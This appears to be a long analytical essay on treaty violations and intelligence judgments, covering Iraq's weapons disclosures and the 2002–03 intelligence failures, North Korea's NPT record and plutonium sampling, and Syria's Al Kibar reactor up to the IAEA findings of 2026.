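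In early 1995 UNSCOM confronted Iraq with evidence that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its civilian laboratories could use. In July Iraq admitted making biological agents but implausibly denied having put them into weapons. On 7 August Kamel fled to Jordan after a family feud. He told UN inspectors and American intelligence about biological warheads, the crash programme of 1990 and a network of suppliers in Europe.

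More may have come out because of Kamel's defection than through his testimony. Iraq's government did not know what he would say, so it listed every secret he knew and disclosed them all. To put the blame on him, officials locked boxes of documents, microfilm and centrifuge parts in a henhouse on his chicken farm and hinted to inspectors that they should look there. Iraq now acknowledged that it had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents before the Gulf War. In 2004 CIA analysts concluded that the disclosures had been a genuine attempt to come clean and that Iraq's major efforts at concealment had ended in 1995. At the time, however, the disclosures convinced sceptical governments that Iraq always had more to hide.

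### The evidence of 2002 and 2003

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for four years. In a joint estimate in October 2002, the US intelligence agencies reported "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and "high confidence" that it had biological weapons. They thought it probably also had up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. Duelfer's *Finding the Truth* describes the Iraq Survey Group, which the US government sent to look for these weapons between May 2003 and September 2004. The group found no nuclear programme after 1991, no biological stockpile and no substantial chemical one. The agencies were right only about Iraq's missiles, some of which exceeded the permitted range.

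The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), by a panel that President Bush appointed, is the fullest account of what went wrong. It covers how the intelligence agencies reached their judgments. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) reviews the separate dispute over whether those judgments caused the war. Some scholars think that fear of Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists drove the decision, and others think that the aim was to extend American dominance. If the second group is right, better intelligence might not have prevented the invasion.

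The nuclear judgment depended mainly on aluminium tubes. In March 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength tubes, over 100,000 of them according to Albright (2003). The CIA believed they were rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. The army's experts on conventional weapons made the CIA more confident by advising that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets.

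The Department of Energy, which had the government's best nuclear expertise, disagreed. It accepted that Iraq could turn the tubes into centrifuges, but thought they would be so poor that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 of them to make one bomb a year. The State Department's intelligence bureau sided with it, and so did the IAEA after inspections resumed in late 2002. All three thought the tubes were for 81-millimetre rockets. Iraq had declared such rockets to inspectors in 1996, and their tubes had the same dimensions and alloy. The army's experts did not know this. In September 2002 a CIA officer proposed obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already made up its mind.

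The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the tubes were for rockets. It also found that the manufacturing tolerances, which had looked suspicious, were tight because Iraqi engineers were under pressure to fix inaccurate rockets. They had no time to find the cause, so they tightened the specifications in the hope that this would help. According to a defence of the CIA's position in National Review, an Iraqi agent claimed that the tubes were for race-car parts in Lebanon. This lie was weak evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges, because UN sanctions barred Iraq from buying them for any purpose, and a buyer of rocket parts had as much reason to lie as a buyer of centrifuge parts.

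The claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger rested on even weaker evidence. In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports, one of which described a deal for 500 tons of uranium concentrate. The CIA sent a retired ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger in February 2002. A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no such contract, though he had once suspected that an Iraqi delegation wanted to discuss uranium. In October an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents that supposedly recorded the sale. The State Department's intelligence bureau warned that month that they might be fakes, but CIA analysts did not obtain copies for several months.

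President Bush repeated the broader claim about African uranium in January 2003, attributing it to the British government. The IAEA recognised the documents as forgeries as soon as it examined them. They contained forged signatures and wrong official titles, and one gave the wrong weekday for a meeting. The Iraq Survey Group found no sign that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991. In 2001 a Ugandan businessman had offered Iraq uranium, apparently from the Congo, and the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi turned him down, citing the sanctions.

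The Department of Energy doubted that the tubes were for a nuclear programme but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding one, partly because of the Niger reports. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The WMD Commission found no political pressure on analysts, but the energy department's own representative told it that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and contradict the conclusion. The agencies therefore appeared to agree despite serious doubts about the main evidence.

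The agencies were most confident about biological weapons, where they had their worst source, an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany codenamed Curveball. The National Security Archive (2007) identifies him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. He described laboratories on trucks that made biological agents while evading inspectors. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* explains that German intelligence controlled him and refused to let the Americans question him directly. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him without trying to check whether he was reliable. Three other people supplied one report each. American intelligence had officially labelled one of them a fabricator in May 2002, but his report still went into the October estimate. Another later retracted his story.

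American officials had several warnings about Curveball. One who met him in 2000 noticed that he had a severe hangover and spoke good English, although the Germans had said he could not speak it. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite images showed a wall across the path he said the trucks used, but analysts suggested that Iraq had put it up temporarily to fool them. That autumn a German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be making things up. In December one of the chief's subordinates argued against relying on him, but the CIA's weapons analysts prevailed. The division chief says he repeated the warning to the agency's deputy director, John McLaughlin, shortly before Secretary of State Colin Powell used the material at the UN in February 2003. McLaughlin says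 he doesn't remember this.

German officials later told Drogin and Goetz of the Los Angeles Times that Curveball had never claimed to make germ weapons or to have seen anyone make them. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim, recorded by the WMD Commission, that he was present at an accident with biological agents that killed several co-workers. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), he had described seven mobile units, three of them already in production, but the group found none. American forces found two suspicious trailers, but they were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

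### Why Iraq looked guilty

Iraq secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical and biological weapons in 1991. Officials later said they had feared an attack if they admitted to weapons nobody knew about. They burned some weapons, blew up others and poured chemicals into the ground, and they destroyed most of the records that could have proved it. Inspectors wanted to account for every warhead, but without those records they could not. After his capture, Saddam told his American interrogators that destroying the weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake.

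In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes how both admission and denial then worked against Iraq. Each new admission proved that Iraq had lied before, which made the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions, but denial also kept the sanctions in place. Iraqi leaders therefore tended to admit only part of the truth, which damaged them further. For example, they admitted making biological agents but falsely denied loading them into weapons.

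Fear of punishment explains more of what Iraq did than fear of looking weak, though the fear of looking weak may have mattered at first. Many people have assumed that Saddam was bluffing about hidden weapons because he feared looking weak to Iran and to his enemies at home. UN inspectors suggested this to Washington and London as early as 1992, and American investigators reached the same view after the war. *Sanctions with Inspectors* found no new support for it in the Iraqi records, and some of the records seem to contradict it. In early 2002, for example, officials considered publishing Iraq's old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer American accusations. A government that wanted its enemies to fear hidden weapons would hardly have considered this. The officials decided against it because publication would have exposed former suppliers, revealed details of missiles and, by their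 own account, broken non-proliferation rules.

Iraqi officials also misled one another. When Saddam ordered full cooperation, some of his subordinates ignored the order, and ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to believe it. Some people buried centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the regime to fall. Scientists proposed new weapons projects, which their superiors rejected. Senior officials doubted Saddam when he told them Iraq had no weapons, and he kept asking them to confirm that it had no active programmes. An outsider who heard only the question could have thought he was interested in restarting one.

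After inspectors returned in late 2002, Iraqi officials told their staff never to mention nerve gas in any communication, so that nobody would take a stray remark as evidence. Outsiders mistook this precaution for an attempt to clean up the sites.

Governments outside Iraq share the responsibility. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that sanctions should not end merely because Iraq complied on weapons. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and the following year he stopped cooperating. *Sanctions with Inspectors* therefore criticises Braut-Hegghammer's account for blaming Iraqi mismanagement too much. In the payoff model, Iraq faced the penalty L whether it cheated or not, so it had no reason to keep proving that it was not cheating.

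Saddam may not have given up his weapons ambitions. Britain's Iraq Inquiry quotes the Iraq Survey Group's finding that he wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons. *Sanctions with Inspectors* argues that he hedged in the first years after the 1991 war and then stopped. Neither view supports the charge that he had banned weapons in 2003.

### How the first error led to the second

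In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq's obstruction came more from a wish to preserve future options than from fear of revealing past misdeeds. This was reasonable a few months after the truck convoy, but Braut-Hegghammer found that the agencies never seriously reconsidered the judgement, even as Iraq's behaviour changed. American analysts had been badly wrong in 1990, and in 2002 they worried about another surprise like that of 1991. Kay had caught Iraq moving its equipment in 1991. The nuclear analyst Albright points out that what Kay said about the tubes in September 2002 contrasts sharply with what he said after leading the search for weapons.

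Analysts were right that Iraq was good at hiding things, but they applied this lesson in a way that made their theory impossible to disprove. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. When UN inspectors searched for mobile laboratories for years and found nothing, the CIA concluded in a memorandum that the laboratories must be "well hidden". A failed search is weak evidence of innocence if the target is skilled at concealment, but it can't be evidence of guilt. Each denial and each empty building should have left the probability of a violation unchanged or lowered it slightly, and a long series of them should have lowered it a good deal.

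The analysts had also learned to distrust inspectors more than defectors, which was a mistake. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the Kamel affair as proof that defectors often reveal more than inspectors do. But in 2003 the inspectors correctly judged the tubes and the Niger papers, while the laboratories were a defector's invention. Unlike the inspectors of the 1980s, those of 2003 could examine sites and documents that bore directly on the accusations. Blix thought Iraq's proposals for settling the remaining questions could have worked within months. That was surely worth waiting for when the nuclear case for an invasion rested on "moderate confidence".

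After missing Iraq's programme before 1991, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol, a supplement to a state's safeguards agreement, and approved the model text in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more than its nuclear material, including fuel-cycle research, factories that make enrichment equipment and every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also take samples from surfaces and soil to look for traces of undeclared work.

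At Tuwaitha these powers would have let inspectors walk from the reactors to the buildings where Iraq was developing its separators. Iraq removed the topsoil at Rashdiya, which suggests how much it feared sampling. The protocol would have helped less with the production plants, which were far from any declared site, because inspectors would still have needed a tip about where to look. The protocol is also voluntary, so a state that plans to cheat can refuse it. Refusal proves little, because some members with no known weapons programme have also refused.

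## North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, apparently because the Soviet Union would not otherwise sell it nuclear power reactors. In 1992 IAEA inspectors took samples at its main nuclear site and found that its first declaration was false, but North Korea stopped them from learning how much it had left out. It later froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. When that deal collapsed, it became the only member to leave the treaty, and then tested a bomb.

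### Reactors for a signature

North Korea had wanted a nuclear power plant since the 1960s, but Moscow refused to supply one in 1967. By then, according to a Hungarian diplomatic report in the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 1967–2000*, the Soviets knew hardly anything about the operation of a research reactor they had helped North Korea build. By March 1985, Moscow and Pyongyang were close to a preliminary agreement on a plant. North Korea also expected the plant to bring it prestige, according to a dispatch by Hungary's ambassador, Taraba (1985).

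Meanwhile North Korea was building a reactor of its own at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometres north of the capital. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) dates the start of construction to 1980. The reactor ran on natural uranium, so the fuel did not need enriching, and its design was ideal for making weapons-grade plutonium, enough for about one bomb a year. American intelligence discovered the reactor in the early or mid-1980s, and Western governments became concerned. According to Carrel-Billiard and Wing (2010), Moscow would apparently supply the power reactors only if North Korea joined the treaty. North Korea joined on 12 December 1985, but the Soviet Union dissolved without having delivered the power reactors.

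Technology is a clearer reason for signing here than in any other case, but it doesn't settle whether North Korea meant to comply. The treaty lets a member run a reactor like the one at Yongbyon, and even extract plutonium from its fuel, as long as inspectors can account for the material. No North Korean document comparable to the Soviet order of 1971 has come to light. Still, North Korea had begun building the reactor five years before it signed, and Albright writes that few people doubt it intended to make large quantities of plutonium for weapons. Given this evidence and what North Korea did next, it most likely joined without meaning to comply.

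A new member of the treaty has 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. North Korea took more than six years, and for much of that time it demanded that the United States first remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea. President George H. W. Bush announced their withdrawal in September 1991, and the safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992. The Yongbyon reactor had been running without inspection since 1986. Many members have been late with their agreements, but most of them had nothing to inspect. North Korea's delay was more suspicious because it was running a reactor and building a plant to extract plutonium.

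### How the samples contradicted the declaration

A reactor turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium. To use the plutonium in a bomb, technicians must dissolve the fuel and extract the plutonium chemically. This step, called reprocessing, leaves a large volume of radioactive waste. In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had reprocessed fuel only once at its new plant, in the spring of 1990, and had recovered about 100 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods. A bomb takes several kilograms. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that North Korea's foreign minister told an American delegation the IAEA could see "anything it likes".

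Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians handle freshly purified plutonium. Laboratories in Europe and the United States found three things wrong.

The first piece of evidence was the date of reprocessing. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when it took place. After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241, after two years about 10, and after three years about 16. If North Korea had purified plutonium only in 1990, all the residues should have been the same age. According to Albright, they pointed to separate reprocessing campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

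The second problem was that the plutonium did not match the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium. Plutonium and waste from the same rods should have the same share, but the samples differed. In an IAEA (1993) briefing to the UN Security Council, Hans Blix, the agency's head, compared them to two gloves that did not match. The mismatch meant that there had to be more plutonium and more waste somewhere. Finally, the fuel had spent longer in the reactor than North Korea said, so it had probably yielded more plutonium.

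North Korea replied that old waste from a laboratory experiment in 1975 had mixed with newer waste, and that the IAEA had overlooked how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. Some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the discrepancies, but it could not explain the residues in the glove boxes, and North Korea's claim of a single campaign was false. The residues were much stronger evidence than the aluminium tubes in the Iraqi case, because they came from North Korea's own equipment and did not require guessing what a purchase was for.

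The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing, because all three tests measured proportions, which are the same in a gram as in a kilogram. Inspectors considered two explanations. If North Korea had secretly reprocessed more fuel from its research reactor, it had gained at most a few tens of grams. If it had used fuel from the Yongbyon reactor, it might have several kilograms. American intelligence knew that this reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989. Albright estimated that this was long enough to remove at least half the fuel, which would have contained about 7 kilograms of plutonium.

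The CIA concluded that North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, but the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. According to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, American agencies later restated this as a claim that North Korea already had one or two weapons, then returned to the more cautious wording in January 2003. The amount of plutonium is still disputed. In 2008 North Korea handed over thousands of pages of reactor records, which showed no large early separation. Albright, who in 1994 had thought 6 to 13 kilograms possible, said the records were consistent and would have been very hard to forge. Lewis, in *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns*, puts the range for the 1990 campaign at 90 grams to 9 kilograms.

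### The waste sites and the first withdrawal

Waste offered the best way to narrow that range. Blix told the Security Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite images from the United States showed two likely places to look for it. One was laid out like a waste store that inspectors knew from Tuwaitha in Iraq, and North Korea had recently covered it with earth and planted trees there. The other was a building near the reprocessing plant. Earlier images showed two storeys and a pair of trenches leading to the plant, but workers had since banked up soil around the lower storey. Two IAEA officials had visited the building in September 1992, before the agency received the images, and had seen a one-storey military store.

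Blix first asked informally for another visit. On 9 February 1993 he requested special inspections of both sites, the first time the IAEA had used this power to seek access to an undeclared site. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work, and objected to the agency's use of another country's intelligence. An honest government might have said the same, especially with American and South Korean forces about to hold a large exercise nearby. But the IAEA offered to discuss how to protect military secrets, and an honest government would have had less reason to bury a storey of the building. Together with the samples, the refusal was strong evidence that North Korea was hiding waste.

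The IAEA's Board of Governors backed the request on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, which allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. On 1 April the board found that North Korea was not complying. The board also found that the agency could not verify that North Korea had kept its nuclear material out of weapons, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty.

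North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, according to WISE International. It then claimed a "unique status" and said, in a letter circulated by the United Nations (1994), that the United States had accepted this. On this view, it had to give inspectors only enough access to show that it had diverted nothing since February 1993, and that did not include access to the waste sites.

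The withdrawal clause lets a state leave the treaty after it has been caught cheating. North Korea's safeguards agreement lasted only as long as its membership of the treaty, so by leaving it could end the inspectors' rights just when they had found signs of cheating. In the payoff model, a state that withdraws gives up the benefits of membership but keeps its covert programme, and it suffers the loss L only if other governments still punish it. Threatening to leave can also help the state, because governments that want to keep it in the treaty may offer concessions.

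### The 1994 crisis and the Agreed Framework

The fuel in the Yongbyon reactor also held evidence of how the reactor had been used. If rods from certain positions had been there since 1986, as North Korea said, it could not have removed most of the fuel in 1989. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor without the safeguards the IAEA had asked for. It refused to let inspectors select a few hundred rods to measure, and offered to let them sample rods later from a storage pond, where nobody could tell which part of the reactor they came from. It worked around the clock with a second unloading machine, and by early June the evidence was lost.

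The United States tried to organise sanctions but met opposition from China and Japan when drafting a resolution. The IAEA cut off North Korea's technical aid, worth about $250,000 a year, and North Korea left the agency but not the treaty. American officials also considered bombing Yongbyon. In June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, where North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, agreed to resume talks.

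The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea promised to freeze the Yongbyon reactor, its reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction, all under IAEA monitoring, and eventually to dismantle them. In return, the United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, which are less convenient for making bomb material, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready. The unloaded fuel would stay at Yongbyon in sealed containers. Inspectors could not finish checking North Korea's earlier declaration until much of the new reactor project was complete, but they had to finish before North Korea received the key nuclear parts. Lewis quotes three American officials who dealt with the crisis and who recall that President Clinton and his advisers thought it more urgent to prevent further plutonium production than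 to establish how much North Korea had already separated.

### Empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was breaking the deal. Satellites had detected a large excavation in a mountain at Kumchang-ri, north-west of Yongbyon, and some analysts thought it might hold a secret reactor or reprocessing plant. North Korea denied this and demanded payment for a visit. After months of talks it let American experts in. The United States provided more food aid but denied that this was payment for the visit.

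The experts visited in May 1999 and found an unfinished network of empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant, and that its layout was unsuitable for the reactor analysts had feared. A second visit a year later found no significant change.

The suspicion about the tunnels at Kumchang-ri was a false alarm. It was reasonable, because North Korea had cheated elsewhere and given a false declaration in 1992, but that was not evidence of what the tunnels contained. Acting on the suspicion would have done far more harm than the visit did, since a strike would have hit an empty mountain and probably ended the freeze. But the visit cleared only Kumchang-ri. Uranium enrichment needs no reactor and much less space than the tunnels offered, so a small enrichment programme elsewhere would have been harder to detect.

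### Enrichment and the second withdrawal

By 2002 American agencies believed that North Korea had a uranium enrichment programme, with help from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In October an American envoy, James Kelly, confronted officials in Pyongyang. According to his delegation, the officials admitted that the programme existed. North Korea later said that it had claimed only a right to nuclear weapons. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment, but it committed North Korea to carrying out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants.

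There was good evidence that North Korea had sought centrifuges, but weaker evidence that it could make bomb material with them. In November 2002 the CIA estimated that a plant under construction could be fully operational by mid-decade. In 2007 American intelligence said it had only moderate confidence that North Korea was still trying to enrich uranium on a production scale. The basic suspicion proved sound in November 2010, when North Korea showed visiting American experts a newly built centrifuge plant at Yongbyon, which it said was for reactor fuel. The plant would have been hard to build without years of earlier work.

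The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries in late 2002. North Korea then expelled the IAEA inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty, as the Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program* recounts. It argued that it needed to give only one day's notice because it had used up the rest of the notice period in 1993. The other members have never formally agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

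Braun, Hecker and colleagues write in *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* (2016) that North Korea restarted the reactor in January 2003 and told American officials in April that it had a nuclear deterrent. By June it had reprocessed the rods unloaded in 1994, which gave it an estimated 20 to 28 kilograms of plutonium. Its first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006, had a yield of less than one kiloton, according to the US government statement in the Nautilus Institute's *Report on North Korean Nuclear Program*.

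By January 2026 North Korea had probably assembled around 60 warheads and had enough material for at least 90, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). In August President Trump put the number of warheads at 57. The next day South Korea's defence minister told lawmakers that the usual estimate was 80 to 120, but he later attributed this to a private institute (Prokerala, *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026). The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, so it relies on satellite images and open sources. It reported in August that North Korea had built a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, with room for up to 28 groups of linked centrifuges (ExchangeMonitor, *IAEA*, 2026). By late October the exterior of another extension to the enrichment facilities there was complete, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external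 works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

### Was the Agreed Framework worth it?

Defenders of the Agreed Framework point to the plutonium that North Korea did not make. On Albright's assumptions, the small reactor would have produced about 40 kilograms between 1995 and 2002, enough for eight bombs. The next larger reactor could have added 200 kilograms, enough for forty bombs, if North Korea had finished it by 1997. That date was optimistic for a country so short of money, but the freeze did have a lasting effect on the larger reactors, neither of which North Korea ever completed.

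Critics say the United States rewarded a state for breaking a treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S.-North Korean Nuclear Agreement* (1995) stresses that the programme violated both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1992 declaration with South Korea. Koch, Scheber and Guthe object in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) that Washington moved from threats to inducements after signing. They think North Korea compromised only when it feared military action, and only temporarily. Some critics also warned that the promised reactors could yield plutonium for more than 60 bombs a year. The Nautilus Institute's *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle* replies that the frozen reactors were designed to make weapons-grade plutonium, which bomb designers prefer, and that North Korea was better able to reprocess fuel from those reactors.

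The critics are right that the deal set a bad precedent. In the payoff model, it made L small or negative, since North Korea received oil and the promise of better reactors after being caught. The deal also left the unloaded fuel in the country, so North Korea could resume its plutonium programme within weeks of the deal's collapse. But the freeze was better than the alternatives in 1994, which were sanctions that lacked Chinese and Japanese support, or a strike that risked war.

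Ending the freeze in 2002 is harder to defend. North Korea had broken its word on enrichment, and a freeze that did not cover enrichment would have become less valuable every year. But by the CIA's estimate the enrichment plant was still years from full operation, whereas North Korea needed only about six months to extract several bombs' worth of plutonium from the stored fuel.

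## Syria: a destroyed reactor and an incomplete chemical declaration

Syria broke two treaties. It had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty for about thirty years when it began secretly building a reactor with North Korean help. Israel bombed the reactor in 2007. In 2013 Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention to avoid an American attack, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals while hiding other weapons from the inspectors. Since President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new government has let inspectors into sites that Assad kept closed, so outsiders can now check earlier suspicions against what remains of both programmes.

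### The building at Al Kibar

Syria joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and had one small research centre under safeguards, according to VOA. American officials think its nuclear cooperation with North Korea began around 1997 under Assad's father, Hafez, who took power after Syria joined the treaty. Construction of the reactor started around 2001. Syria looks like a member that changed course after joining, since nothing suggests that it planned to build such a reactor in 1969.

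US intelligence officials explained their evidence to reporters in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (April 2008). For years, US intelligence had known only that North Korean nuclear specialists were meeting senior Syrians. In 2005 it received indications of a joint project in the eastern province of Deir al-Zor (Dair Alzour in IAEA documents). Analysts searched satellite images and found a large building at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates. Its exterior was already complete, and they could see no cooling system, heavy ventilation or power supply that would mark it as a reactor. The builders had added thin outer walls and a false roof to hide an outline like that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon.

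In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some before the building was enclosed. Analysts matched the building's doors, windows and ducts to satellite images. The interior photographs showed a steel-lined reactor vessel of reinforced concrete, with tubes for fuel and control rods arranged much like those in North Korea's Yongbyon reactor. Only North Korea had built reactors of this type in the previous 35 years. Another photograph, taken in Syria, showed the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant with Ibrahim Othman, the head of the Syrian Atomic Energy Commission.

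The cooling system was further evidence, with pipes running up a canyon from the Euphrates to an underground tank and another pipeline returning the heated water to the river. The officials had considered other uses for the building, but it had no power lines, no fuel tanks or turbines for an oil-fired power station, and no irrigation pipes. Once the pump house was finished in early August 2007, the reactor needed no more work visible to satellites.

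The officials would not say where the photographs came from. According to *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), in early March 2007 agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, copied secret files from Othman's computer at his home in Vienna while he was in the city for a meeting of the IAEA's board. The dates fit, so the files were probably the source of the photographs. Inspectors visiting Syria's one declared centre would have learned nothing about Al Kibar.

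### Why Washington declined to strike and Israel did not

According to a participant quoted by Bob Woodward in the Washington Post (reproduced in Arms Control Wonk, 2011), CIA director Michael Hayden told President Bush he had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear work for ten years. He said he had medium confidence that North Korea had built the reactor and low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme.

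American intelligence officials believed that the reactor at Al Kibar was for weapons, because they could think of no other use for its plutonium. They had only "low confidence" in this judgment because they had little direct evidence. Syria could not make a bomb without a reprocessing plant, and they had found none near the site. They also could not tell reporters where Syria would have got its uranium. The missing plant was weak evidence of innocence, though, since Syria would not have needed it until the fuel had spent months in a working reactor.

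Bush told Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify an attack "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program", as TradeArabia's *Bush 'considered attack on Syrian facility'* reports from his memoir. Bush also feared "severe blowback" from bombing a country without warning, and his advisers thought a covert raid too risky, according to Ynetnews. The Cipher Brief's *Book Review* of a history of the operation argues that the failure over Iraq's weapons had made an American strike politically impossible. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian reactor* puts more of the blame on the administration for distorting the Iraqi intelligence. On either account, the false alarm over Iraq in 2003 made Washington more cautious about Syria's actual violation.

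Bush instead proposed diplomacy backed by the threat of force, which Olmert called "very disturbing". Israel regarded a Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to its existence and had little time to act. American officials expected weeks or months of testing before the reactor ran normally, but they had to assume it could start at any moment. Bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material along the Euphrates. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007. American officials said Israel had not asked for a "green light" and that they had not given one.

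The two governments agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about which mistake would be worse. A third option was to give the photographs to the IAEA. An undeclared reactor broke Syria's safeguards obligations whatever its purpose, so the agency could have demanded a visit without proving a weapons programme. Syria would probably have stalled, as North Korea had, and the warning would have deprived Israel of surprise. But if Syria had refused a visit, the violation would have been on record while the building still stood.

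### How Syria cleared the site

Syria denied that the building was nuclear and began removing it. Workers covered the ruin with tarpaulins, took out heavy equipment and did much of the work at night. On 10 October they blew up what remained. The explosion exposed the thick concrete of the reactor vessel and the shielded rooms around it, which matched the model American analysts had made from the photographs. By the end of October they had buried the debris. They later put up a light metal building there and began connecting the pumps to a water-treatment plant.

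A government might also bury the remains of a secret missile factory, so clearing the site did not by itself prove that it was nuclear. But if the building had been harmless, Syria could have embarrassed Israel by inviting inspectors to look at the rubble.

Israel and the United States said almost nothing about the raid for seven months. The Americans later explained that they had not wanted to push Syria into retaliating. Other governments hardly criticised the raid, partly because they had little information about it. The Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* contrasts this with the outcry when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

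The IAEA received the American evidence only in 2008, after Syria had removed or buried most of the building. Inspectors visited once, that June, and found particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said they came from Israeli munitions, but uranium munitions normally contain depleted uranium, not natural uranium. Syria then refused further visits and would not discuss the site in detail. The agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, had said that Syria was obliged to report even plans for a nuclear facility, but he was reluctant to reach a verdict on other countries' intelligence. The agency never requested a special inspection.

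Under his successor, Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), dated 24 May, assessed what the building had been. Amano said that Syria had had "ample time" to cooperate and that the agency now knew enough to draw a conclusion, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*. In June the board found Syria in non-compliance. Its resolution, IAEA (2011), noted the agency's conclusion that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Syria had delayed this finding by almost four years by clearing the site and refusing access. The board referred the matter to the UN Security Council, which took no action.

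### The fuel that turned up in 2026

In June 2025 Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised the IAEA unrestricted access. By then, the results were ready for samples that inspectors had taken in 2024 at three places linked to Al Kibar. The samples from one of these places contained many particles of processed natural uranium, some of the kind left by converting ore concentrate into uranium oxide, according to the Arms Control Association (2025).

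The larger discovery came from a store that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) identifies as "Site 99". Israel had bombed its entrances soon after Assad fell and threatened to bomb it again if anyone tried to reach the nuclear material inside. When American officials raised the subject, Syrian officials said they had not known the material was there. Syria reported the discovery to the IAEA in a letter of 17 July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. Inspectors who visited in August found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. According to Murphy's *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (2026), 55 tonnes of this were fuel rods made in Syria. That is roughly one full load for a Yongbyon-type reactor.

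Excavators at Al Kibar also uncovered the buried cooling system, and the IAEA confirmed that the building had been a gas-cooled graphite reactor (Zappei, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, 2026). The agency linked another location to "planned reprocessing activities" (Associated Press, *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, 2026). Syria therefore had an answer to both questions that American intelligence could not settle in 2007: where the fuel would come from and how Syria meant to extract the plutonium.

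Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current head, called the reactor "almost completed" and very efficient at making weapons material, but said that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy (2026), in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). His caution is appropriate because the IAEA checks material rather than motives, but an analyst can go further. Syria hid a nearly finished reactor that could not supply electricity, a load of fuel and a plan for reprocessing. The reactor was most likely for weapons, as the Americans had believed with "low confidence".

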